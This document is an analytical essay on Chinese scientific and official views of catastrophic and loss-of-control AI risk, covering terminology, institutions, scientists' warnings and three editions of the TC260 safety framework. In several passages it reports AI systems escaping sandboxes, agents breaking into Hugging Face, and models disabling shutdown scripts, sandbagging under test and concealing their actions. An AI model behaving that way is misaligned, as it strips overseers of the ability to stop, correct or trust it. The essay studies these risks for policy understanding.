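# How Chinese scientists and officials view catastrophic and loss-of-control risks from AI

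## The words, institutions and documents behind Chinese discussion of AI risk

Scientists, officials and companies in China disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could one day escape human control or cause a disaster on the scale of a war or a pandemic. Their views matter outside China because Chinese and American developers are the main builders of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Sheehan (2024) wrote in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that for most of the preceding five years, outsiders could not tell whether Chinese scientists or policymakers shared the fears of some leading Western researchers. Their views are now partly public. Prominent Chinese computer scientists have voiced such fears since about 2020, and official documents have included them since 2024. Others in China think the danger is remote or suspect that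 American alarm is meant to hold China back.

Two Chinese words make views on AI risk in China harder to interpret. Translators use both "safety" and "security" for *anquan*, and officials use *shikong*, "loss of control", for other problems as well as runaway AI. Readers can also go wrong by giving a newspaper editorial the same weight as a Party decision.

### Catastrophic risk, loss of control and open-weight models

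A catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on the scale of mass death or worse. People may cause such harm through misuse or by accident, or an AI system may cause it by acting on its own. One example of misuse appears in the 2025 edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding official statement of AI risks and countermeasures, which warns that terrorists could learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons from AI systems that look up documents before they answer. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls this warning perhaps the most detailed official Chinese acknowledgment that modern training gives models knowledge with both military and civilian uses. A terrorist who obtained a recipe for a pathogen this way might kill thousands, even though the AI did only what he asked and he could close the program at any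 time.

Loss of control (失控, *shikong*) means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. In September 2026 Reuters reported on Beijing's plans for this danger. The Straits Times, The Standard and CNA carried different versions of the article under the title *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The framework's 2024 edition describes a future system that obtains outside resources, copies itself and seeks power. Shutting down the original would then achieve little, because copies would be running on machines its developers do not own.

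A milder case occurred in August 2026, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) in which the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it. Such a breach evades one restriction, and it becomes loss of control only if people then cannot stop or correct the model.

An ordinary malfunction is one that people can still correct, as when a translation program garbles a contract and its owner switches it off and repairs it. In a loss of control, people can no longer correct the system, though the damage may be as minor as wasted electricity. The categories can also overlap, as when a criminal deliberately releases a system that nobody, including the criminal, can then stop.

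Chinese officials also use "loss of control" for lesser problems than a runaway AI. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planner and the industry ministry listed "operational loss of control" among the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. According to The Standard, they told developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour, which assumes that someone is still in charge. The framework's 2025 edition has a passage on "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to weapons, where the concern is that people will misuse information that gets out. How often *shikong* appears in official texts is therefore a poor measure of how seriously officials take a runaway AI.

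An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese developers have increasingly promoted such models, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep the parameters of their leading models private. Releasing the parameters affects both kinds of danger, because a developer cannot recall a copy that someone has downloaded and altered. Sheehan and Singer regard the 2025 framework as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open models, including the risk that criminals will find it easier to train "malicious models". Chinese developers answer that open models also help defenders, because security teams can inspect and adapt them. Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, gave them one good example when it said it had used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to analyse an intrusion by escaped OpenAI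 agents in July 2026. It said more restricted American models had proved less useful.

### One word for safety and security

The word *anquan* (安全) can mean either safety or security. Chinese readers tell from context which is meant, but translators have to choose. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets strategic direction, and adopted a long decision on reform. It included the clause 建立人工智能安全监管制度, almost literally "establish an artificial intelligence *anquan* supervision system". The English text that China Daily (2024) published translates this as "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) instead reported a planned "AI security supervision system". Zhang and Li (2025), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, also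 chose "security" in *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*.

Some translators have used both words in the same document. *100 Questions for Study and Guidance*, a translation of an official Party study guide by the American think tank CSIS, uses "AI safety" in the heading for the clause and "AI security" in the text just below. Further down, it calls the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in 2023 the "AI Security Summit", because the name was translated into Chinese and then back into English.

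The choice affects how foreign readers understand the clause. "Safety" suggests inspections to check that a model will not injure people or escape its operators, while "security" suggests a state guarding itself against hackers, spies and dissent. The Chinese text gives some support to both readings. The same sentence includes a promise to strengthen cybersecurity (网络安全, which also uses *anquan*), and the rest of the paragraph covers workplace accidents, food and drugs, and what the English version calls "biosafety and biosecurity".

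The study guide does not resolve the matter. It places AI *anquan* within the "Overall National Security Outlook" of the Party's leader, Xi Jinping, a doctrine that covers fields from the military to the deep sea. The hazards it lists include changes in employment, breaches of privacy and effects on social stability. It calls for AI to be "controllable" but never describes a system that escapes control. The word "controllable" is itself ambiguous. Senior leaders had used it for years, and Sheehan judged from the context that they had mostly meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology.

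Sceptics think the political meaning still comes first. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) bases this view on standards for generative AI due to take effect in November 2025. Developers must test their models with at least 2,000 questions, updated every month. The standards list 31 "main safety and security risks", with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. One of the bodies that drafted the standards also helped write a sample question set, which treats the democratisation of Taiwan as a threat to national unity.

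This is good evidence of what Chinese developers must test for, but weaker evidence that officials care about nothing else. The regulator that put political content first in its tests also guided the framework that includes a scenario of runaway AI. The word *anquan* alone doesn't show which danger a writer means, but the list of hazards that follows usually does. When the list is also unclear, Sheehan uses the awkward but accurate translation "safety/security".

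### The institutions

The Party leadership (Xi, the Politburo of about two dozen top officials, and the larger Central Committee) sets the direction that ministries must follow. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI, turns that direction into rules, and companies must file their models with it before they can legally launch them. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the CAC's guidance and writes many of the country's AI standards. It also publishes the *AI Safety Governance Framework*. *Anquan* appears on the cover of version 3.0 (2026) as "safety" in the title and as part of "cybersecurity" in the committee's name.

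The industry ministry oversees the technology sector, and its large think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), researches policy and tests models. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019) translates parts of an early CAICT paper on AI *anquan*. The translators rendered *anquan* as "security", although the discussion begins with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and public unease about AI itself.

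The science ministry has an expert committee on AI governance, which in 2021 listed human control of AI as one of six ethical norms. The foreign ministry presents China's position abroad and publishes texts such as the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). The state security ministry, which handles espionage and counter-espionage, treats AI partly as a foreign threat. Its minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models could endanger China's critical information infrastructure.

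State-backed laboratories build models and study their hazards. Shanghai AI Lab runs one of the country's largest safety programmes, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence hosted a full-day forum on frontier AI safety in June 2023. Their scientists may advise the government, but they do not make its policy. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network that Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's self-declared counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Concordia AI, a non-state organisation based in Beijing and Singapore, studies AI safety in China, tests models and translates Chinese documents for foreign readers.

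### The documents, in order of authority

In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Concordia AI researcher Ng sorts Chinese policy into layers, from binding regulations down to voluntary standards, with Party directives above them all. The order below extends that scheme to speeches, journals, newspapers and scholars' proposals. Sources with more authority often give less detail. Party leaders tend to write briefly and vaguely, while scholars with no power go into specifics. Claims about what officials believe are safest when the same specific hazard appears in sources at several levels.

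1. Party decisions and leaders' speeches. The day after the 2024 plenum, the Party group in the national legislature's standing committee met to study the decision. It hailed the text as a "programmatic document", according to NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024), and the Party's deadline for the reforms is 2029. Speeches reach the public mostly as official summaries, such as Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), on a Politburo study session. These texts prove that the leadership has endorsed a concern. They often leave open which danger it has in mind, and they do not prove that action will follow. Bit Wise, in *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, calls the 2024 decision aspirational, not descriptive. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, found its clause on AI vaguer than the 2025 summary, which mentions monitoring,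 early warning and emergency response.

2. Laws. The National People's Congress passes these, and a law on severe AI risks would show that the concern had survived bargaining among ministries and companies. China has no general AI law. The government announced plans for one in June 2023, but a senior legislative official later suggested a preference for existing regulations and local trials, as Ng recounts. In August 2026 a foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader legislation. The gap does not prove indifference, since Chinese governments have a long tradition of trying policies locally first.

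3. Binding rules. The CAC has led regulations on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and they are the best guide to what the state will enforce: social stability, control of content and data security. They are a poor guide to what officials fear but have not yet acted on. Ng points out that the CAC could use the same machinery for other purposes, for instance by requiring developers to assess whether a model helps with biological weapons when they register it.

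4. Standards. Most are voluntary on paper, though the CAC's filing process gives some of them force, and officials have begun drafting a mandatory one for AI agents. Standards reveal what testers will measure, and revisions can be telling. In February 2024 TC260 advised providers to watch for long-term risks including deception, self-replication and help with weapons. In May it issued a first draft of a national standard based on that document, and the long-term risks were gone. A standard is not proof of compliance either. In a note to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a translation of the final text, the translators doubt that anyone can enforce its stricter measures amid such fierce competition.

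5. Non-binding frameworks and diplomatic plans. The AI Safety Governance Framework proves that regulators and technical experts consider a risk worth naming. It can also foreshadow rules: TC260 issued a draft plan for the necessary standards four months after the first edition. But the 2025 edition covers nearly thirty risks, and inclusion does not establish priority. Sheehan and Singer believe that its main audience is domestic, partly because the CAC released it during a Chinese cybersecurity week and not at the United Nations a week later. That makes it better evidence of real thinking than a plan for foreign governments, which proves mainly what position Beijing wants others to see.

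6. Party journals. Articles in *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's magazine of theory, and similar outlets establish that an argument is acceptable to editors who answer to the Party. The author's rank matters a good deal. A signed article by a minister, like Chen Yixin's in a government outlet, is evidence of his ministry's worries. It does not amount to a collective decision.

7. State-media commentary. On 14 September 2026 the newspaper *China Daily* dismissed calls by American AI executives for slower development as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, CNA reported. On the same day the authorities released the framework's third edition, with the prevention of loss of control among its principles. A day later a foreign ministry spokesman urged countries to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*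 (2026). The editorial is evidence of suspicion about American motives. It is no evidence that Beijing thinks the danger imaginary.

8. Expert drafts. Scholars have written two model AI laws, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) and AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024). Both contain special requirements for AI systems above a certain size, and neither has any legal force. Such drafts, like scientists' interviews and open letters, record what experts want. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* treats the views of leading intellectuals as clues to future policy, because their ideas help to inspire and frame it. They become evidence of official belief only when officials adopt them.

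## The scientists who warn of catastrophe and loss of control

Some of the most senior figures in Chinese computer science and technology policy believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. They include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Xue Lan, a public policy scholar who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Both are at Tsinghua University. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the concern to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, several years before ChatGPT.

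The early warnings appeared in academic journals. Wang (2020), in *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI risk"), argued that ethical codes and self-regulation by companies would largely fail to contain the dangers of "strong AI", meaning machines with general intelligence. Wang, a historian of science and technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wrote that scholars urgently needed to establish the study of those dangers as a field. That year, Fang Binxing of Guangzhou University wrote that AI systems might come to defend a "right to survive" and harm people to protect themselves. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote the passage in their collection of Chinese and American warnings.

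### The 2021 article by Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and colleagues

The fullest of these early accounts is *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, June 2021). It appeared in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which also funded the work through an advisory project on AI security. The two best-known of its seven authors are Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who has led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Gao Wen, the director of the Peng Cheng laboratory.

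Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can handle many kinds of intellectual task, whereas a narrow system handles one. The authors argued that once such a system could design AI without help, machines would replace the people who write the algorithms, each generation would speed up work on the next, and the results would soon exceed human understanding. They warned that if this recursive self-improvement led to an "intelligence explosion", "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

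People could not count on reading the machine's aims from its inner workings. Liu and colleagues give the example of doctors using a diagnostic system. The doctors can estimate from statistics how reliable it is, but they cannot fully trust a diagnosis when they do not know which factors produced it. Tests would not be enough either, because a machine may obey people while it is weak and stop once it has surpassed them. Liu and colleagues compare the difficulty to the "principal-agent" problem in economics, in which an employer cannot fully observe what an employee does. An AGI could also vary its strategy according to what it knew, so good behaviour in early tests would be weak evidence of how it would act later.

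Much of this comes from *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that machines far cleverer than people could turn against them. The authors borrow his term for the sudden change from obedience to betrayal, the "treacherous turn". They also borrow his four ways of giving a machine acceptable motives:

- direct specification: write down the rules or goals it must follow;
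- domesticity: keep its ambitions small;
- augmentation: start with a mind that already has decent motives and make it cleverer;
- indirect normativity: have it work out which values people would want it to hold.

None of these is easy. The authors say nobody has settled how to define "harm" or "human" in Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must not harm a human.

Huang had been thinking about superhuman machines for six years when *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* appeared, so its concern was not simply imported from Bostrom. Its reference list includes Huang's newspaper essay of January 2015, in which he asked whether people could build a "superbrain". Logogram describes that essay as hopeful. Huang saw no fundamental barrier to a machine that surpassed the brain, and he thought it might be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than humanity.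 He left open whether people would meet "angels or devils".

While AGI is still in research, the paper recommends more interpretable models, standard designs and training data, and explicit rules that limit what a system may do. It also recommends a separate monitor to compare the system's actions with what people expect and interrupt untrustworthy ones. Once AGI is in use, it says, developers should guard against human misuse and give the system human values. The paper also recommends international cooperation and the training of specialists.

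These proposals are weaker than the warning. The monitor could stop a harmful act as it began, but it would have to judge the machine by its behaviour, which the paper says can mislead. Logogram found the section on values incoherent. The section first calls evolutionary algorithms (programs that improve by variation and selection) a "feasible route" to human values. It then says that recreating those values this way would be extremely difficult, and falls back on copying an entire human brain in software.

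The paper reported that mainstream academics did not regard AGI as a direction for research, and that China lagged behind other countries in studying AGI security. It did not claim to represent the views of the profession.

### Whether people could control a superhuman machine

Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has given some of the bleakest warnings. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He said that people had not given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind, and that finding one might take decades. In April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, he said there was still no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to rule out catastrophe, and no practical method for doing so. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*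 (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes both remarks. MIRI is an American group that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, and it chose the quotations to show that China would cooperate.

Zeng's reasoning is partly moral. In an interview that Concordia AI published in March 2024, he said that a superintelligence would see humans the way humans see ants. Wasil and Durgin quote him asking why a superintelligence should be kind to people who are not kind to other forms of life. He concluded that the main obstacle to coexistence lay with humans. On this view, a machine trained to imitate human values perfectly might still be dangerous, because those values include indifference to weaker creatures.

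In June 2025 Yao warned that large models would deceive people once they became sufficiently intelligent, and he called for attention to "existential risks". Such deception is much the same problem as the treacherous turn. People learn a model's intentions by questioning and watching it, and a model that is good at deception could defeat both methods.

Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua professor who helped found AI research in China in 1978, has argued that a machine needs "a certain degree of freedom and initiative" to become intelligent, and that people therefore cannot make it obey them completely. He has also said that people will lose control of machines whose intelligence surpasses their own, and that governments should restrict such machines.

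At the 2022 internet conference in Wuzhen, Zhang Bo said that people had "already lost control" of machines that were still rudimentary. He was talking about neural networks that engineers struggle to control but people can still switch off, so he was criticizing present technology more than reporting a runaway AI. He proposes a "third generation" of AI that would add explicit knowledge to today's methods of learning from data. He has some commercial interest in the subject because he is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems.

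Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, treats control as a problem that engineers can work on in stages. In a late 2024 paper, he and his colleagues described a "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI" with three rungs. On the lowest rung, developers train a model to behave roughly as people wish. On the middle rung, they add methods for intervening in the system more precisely. On the top rung, the system examines its own conduct and keeps improving its understanding of human values. Zhou and his colleagues thought that OpenAI's o1, then a new model that reasoned before answering, had partly reached the top rung.

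The ladder does not answer Zeng's question. Logogram points out that several of the ladder's techniques are still research goals, including methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. It is unclear how any of them would work on a machine as intelligent as a person. The top rung has another problem, because a system that reflects on its values could also reflect on how to appear to hold them. Zhou's programme is still useful for today's models, on which researchers can check whether an intervention worked, but nobody has yet been able to run that check on the machines Zeng is asking about.

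### How soon the danger comes

Huang has given the clearest date, consistently forecasting about 2045 since 2015. In 2024 he predicted that within twenty years AI would be able to do anything a person can do, and do it far faster. He distinguishes sudden dangers, such as the first atomic bomb, from gradual ones, such as pollution from chemical fertilisers. He counts the spread of poor machine-written text as a gradual danger.

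Even before ChatGPT, Zhang Bo saw the risks as "an immediate worry rather than a long-term concern." He meant biased algorithms and deepfake fraud, and in 2022 he dismissed the possibility that people would misuse AI to make weapons. He and Huang are therefore giving timelines for different risks.

Huang expects AGI to arrive around 2045, and Zeng fears it will take decades to find a reason for AGI to protect people. If both are right, researchers have little time to spare even though AGI is still distant.

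The joint texts that Chinese scientists have signed describe the danger as nearer. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that advances in capability and autonomy "may soon massively amplify AI's impact", with risks that include an irreversible loss of human control. Yao was one of the three lead authors, and the co-authors included Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua.

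Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou all sat on the steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which reports that models' ability to undermine human control is "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice". A model may recognise a test and hide what it can do, or pretend to share its developers' aims. The 2021 article had argued in theory that good behaviour under observation proves little, and testers now have to design their work around this problem.

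### Whether safety can keep pace with capability

Zhou calls his answer the "AI-45° Law". He imagines a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other. If the two advance equally, the line rises at 45 degrees. A flatter line means capability is advancing faster than safety, which Zhou thinks is happening now. According to Logogram, his graph resembles one published shortly before by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models.

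Despite its name, the law describes what developers ought to do. Nobody has a unit for measuring safety, let alone one that matches a unit of capability, so no regulator could use the angle to decide whether a company may release a model. Equal progress would also not be enough if safety started behind, because the gap would stay the same. Zhou's law does imply that developers can keep making models more capable as long as they do enough work on safety, which some of his colleagues doubt.

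In March 2023 Huang and Zeng signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, which asked laboratories to stop developing models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In a mid-2025 interview Huang gave no sign of regretting his signature, but he said that people should not blunt a spear because it is too sharp and should build stronger shields instead. He has also called for as much investment in responding to the risks as in development, though he doubts that anyone would provide it. His doubt is consistent with the record of his own institution, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Logogram finds has not been a major producer of safety research.

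In 2023 Zhang Ya-Qin compared AI to nuclear technology, saying that if humankind had had the choice, it might have been best never to discover uranium and radium. He did not conclude that developers should stop, and that November he proposed that they devote 10 per cent of their capital to safety. Lee Kai-Fu, a former head of Google China who had founded an AI company that July, proposed that they devote a fifth of their researchers to it. Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) reports both figures. Yao and Xue also backed a call in November 2023 for a third of all research and development funding to go to safety.

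A demand for a third means one yuan on safety for every two on everything else, while Zhang's tenth means one for every nine. None of the figures is based on an estimate of what it would cost to control an advanced system, and nobody has made an estimate that others accept.

### The joint statements

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement asking the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng signed the statement, which was easy to sign because it called for no particular policy. Singer and colleagues believe that the prominent Chinese signatories, and the Chinese delegates at that year's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, helped make AI safety a legitimate subject for policy in China.

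Some Chinese scientists made more specific demands around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Yao and several other Chinese academics who attended had signed a statement with Western scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award. It warned of an "existential risk to humanity" in the coming decades. The signatories called for an international regulator, compulsory registration and auditing of advanced systems, and procedures for instant shutdown. They also wanted developers to spend 30 per cent of their research budgets on safety.

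The International Dialogues on AI Safety produced very similar proposals. At these Track 2 meetings, scientists and policy experts from China and the West speak for themselves, not for their governments. At the first meeting, held at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, participants asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety. They also proposed "red lines". If a system crossed one, it and all its copies would have to be shut down immediately. Developers would have to convince regulators, during training and again before release, that their most advanced systems would not cross these lines. The texts from that autumn share so much content and so many signatories that they are better read as one campaign than as separate evidence of wide support.

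The second dialogue met in Beijing in March 2024. Its participants warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", from misuse as well as from loss of control, and recalled that scientists and governments had helped to avert nuclear war during the Cold War. Wasil and Durgin list Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang Hongjiang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, among the main signatories. The participants agreed on five red lines:

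1. Self-copying and self-improvement. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
2. Power-seeking. No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
3. Weapons. No system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or to break the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
4. Cyberattacks. No system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm.
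5. Deception. No system should be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

The other lines depend on the fifth, because inspectors can enforce them only if the system does not deceive the inspectors. Regulators must still decide where each line falls, because the wording includes vague terms such as "unduly" and "substantially".

Shutting down every copy is also hard to reconcile with Chinese developers' preference for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released. A government that took the proposal seriously would have to resolve this conflict before a model's release.

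Two later meetings dealt with how to put such limits into practice. Participants in Venice in September 2024 called on countries to prepare for AI emergencies, and those in Shanghai in July 2025 asked developers for evidence that their systems are safe before releasing them.

### What they said and did in 2026

In March Zeng chaired a meeting on a report that he and others are preparing for the World Internet Conference (2026), which organises the Wuzhen gatherings. More than fifty experts from various countries discussed the outline of the report, which covers the risks and governance of frontier AI, and Xue attended as an adviser. On the panel with Sanders in April, Xue said that the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI were "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". This complaint is typical of Xue, who asks which institutions would deal with the machine behaviour that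 Zeng and Yao describe.

Scientists and officials met in Singapore in May to agree on research priorities, and the results appeared in July. Casper and Mindermann put oversight among the most urgent, because developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, and human staff may struggle to check that supervision. The two also want researchers to test, before an open-weight model is released, what it could do if somebody deliberately retrained it to cause harm. The steering committee thus endorsed, for open models, a form of the pre-release inspection that the Ditchley participants had wanted for the most advanced systems.

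That July, Zhou and Xue spoke on related subjects alongside Bengio at a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI, which organised the forum, listed its main themes as open weights, recursive self-improvement and global governance. Five years earlier, Huang, Gao and their co-authors had included recursive self-improvement as a hypothetical step in their argument.

### How much a few famous names prove

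The same few people appear on almost every list above, and they may represent only themselves. Collections of quotations cannot rule this out. Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and did not try to describe the debate over whether those risks were plausible, yet they attribute fears of human extinction only to "some influential minority" of Chinese scholars. Opinion surveys are a better guide to how many researchers agree.

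The list of contributors to the Singapore document is further evidence that the concern has spread beyond the famous names. Besides the steering committee, it includes fourteen people from Chinese institutions, among them Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI, Tsinghua, Fudan and Zhejiang universities, Shanghai AI Lab, and CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. Some of these institutions build or test the models in question. The list is still weak evidence of alarm, since the contributors took part as individuals. The agenda also covers child safety and mental health, and a researcher could support the whole agenda without expecting AI to escape human control.

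Philosophers and social scientists have also joined the discussion. *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (Yang, 2025), written for a research centre at Fudan University, reviews four scientific responses to the danger. One is "scientist AI", which Yang says critics often consider too idealistic. He also notes that academics disagree about the problem itself, with philosophers discussing it as a question of existence, social scientists as an "ontological risk" and natural scientists as a catastrophe.

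Most of the statements that Logogram examined were in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and many came from speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. This is evidence against another suspicion, that the scientists say these things to please or mislead foreigners. Tsinghua's school of public policy translated the full 2024 article by Bengio and colleagues for its readers. Zhang Ya-Qin, Gao, Zhou and Zeng took part in a forum on frontier AI safety in Shanghai in July 2024. Foreign guests also took part, but the host was Concordia AI, a group based partly in Beijing.

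Vanity is harder to rule out as a motive. Logogram thinks it plausible that some experts comment on AI safety largely to join a global class of technical visionaries, most likely those whose interest is recent and thin. Huang's interest is neither recent nor thin, since it goes back to 2015. Zhou came to the subject publicly much later, but vanity seems an unlikely reason for his laboratory to spend money on a large safety programme.

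We can't infer which policies scientists will support from their warnings, even sincere ones. Gao, whose name is on the 2021 article, spoke out against restrictions on AI in 2026.

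## What officials say: a dangerous technology that can be governed

Chinese officials accept part of the scientists' warning but draw a milder conclusion. They think AI may one day escape human control, and that a capable state can prevent this with standards, testing, monitoring and emergency measures while development continues. Their reasoning is scattered across speeches, TC260's frameworks and commentaries in the Party press, and it is more persuasive when put together.

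### The argument for governing AI without slowing it

Party commentators no longer treat the danger as science fiction. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote on *Qiushi*'s website that a long-held fear had come true. Zhong compared the agents to exam candidates who climb out of the room and search the teacher's drawers for the answers. The agents needed no malice to do this, because an agent with a single goal and enough tools can take hundreds or thousands of small steps that add up to a route its designers never imagined. Checking each sentence it produces will therefore not make it safe.

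Zhong quoted the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of a complete loss of control at 10 to 20 per cent, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks people are projecting their own behaviour onto machines. Zhong concluded that the risk was real and called for faster governance, but rejected any refusal to develop or use AI.

An unsigned commentary on *Qiushi*'s website (2026) explains why officials see safety and growth as compatible. The commentator wrote that development needs both speed and steadiness, because it stagnates without speed and becomes reckless without steadiness. In the commentator's view, companies are more willing to invest when clear rules set out what they may do, and the public is more willing to use their products.

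The state would match its effort to the risk. For example, it might leave a translation program mostly alone but closely monitor an agent with access to a power grid. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a broadcast report on the framework's third edition, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft that edition, described three layers of checks. Companies assess their own systems, outside bodies verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. Officials also expect to keep revising the tests and rules, and TC260 has published a new edition of the framework every September since 2024.

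This position lets officials start with the agents that companies sell today, without knowing when AGI will arrive or persuading rival countries to pause. But they need tests that reveal how a system will behave, and a way to stop it if the tests were wrong. TC260's latest edition gives reasons to doubt that they can rely on either.

### Three editions of the framework

In version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024, TC260 said only that it could not rule out an AI that would copy itself, become self-aware and "seek external power". According to The Straits Times, this was the first explicit scenario of its kind in China, and it ended with AI competing with humans for control. The framework's remedies lacked detail. SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, notes in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that version 1.0 gave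 separate advice to different groups, such as developers and users, and introduced the grading of AI systems only as a concept.

Version 2.0, a year later, described a more abrupt scenario, in which AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it acquired resources and copied itself. A leap would be harder to regulate than gradual improvement, because officials might not have time to see warning signs in tests and tighten the rules. TC260 also adopted the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, including "AI breaking loose".

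The remedies became more specific too. Sheehan and Singer found that TC260 wanted humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, and suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. It asked developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training, to keep that knowledge from terrorists. It also set out five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the edition had brought existential risks into policy considerations.

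In 2024, TC260 had described the danger as a scenario it could not rule out. In version 3.0, published in September 2026, it described part of that danger as already under way. It wrote that models had begun to optimise and improve themselves in a "self-accelerating" trend, and that people needed to watch whether the technology's speed and direction would exceed what they could foresee and control.

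It also listed behaviour that the industry had reported. Some models, when ordered to shut down, had rewritten or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with their task. Others had recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Others had broken out of isolated environments into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 concluded that such behaviour raised new problems for interrupting AI systems and for the validity of safety tests, and the official position that AI can be governed depends on both.

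Most of the new remedies concern agents. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* ("China's chilling warning of AI risk"), a Korean analysis, compares them to the way a company manages its staff. Each agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person approves its high-risk actions. When the operator retires an agent, it cancels the agent's credentials and ends any processes still running. TC260 also recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under supervision and with some tolerance for mistakes. These are legal arrangements, unlike the isolated computing environments that models have escaped from. TC260 also promises to study common guidelines for "catastrophic risks".

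Open-weight models leave a gap in this scheme, because a one-click control would not reach downloaded copies. TC260 acknowledges that users may remove the safety mechanisms from these models. It also criticises closed models, because outsiders struggle to audit them.

None of the three editions is binding. In CCTV's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!"), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law called the framework a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies. A company that ignores it therefore takes some risk.

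### From the 2024 Party decision to Xi's 2026 speech

The clause on AI *anquan* in the Party decision of July 2024 carries more authority than any edition of the framework, but it does not describe AI escaping human control. Version 1.0 of the framework followed two months later, though not necessarily because of the decision. TC260 said it wrote that edition to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal.

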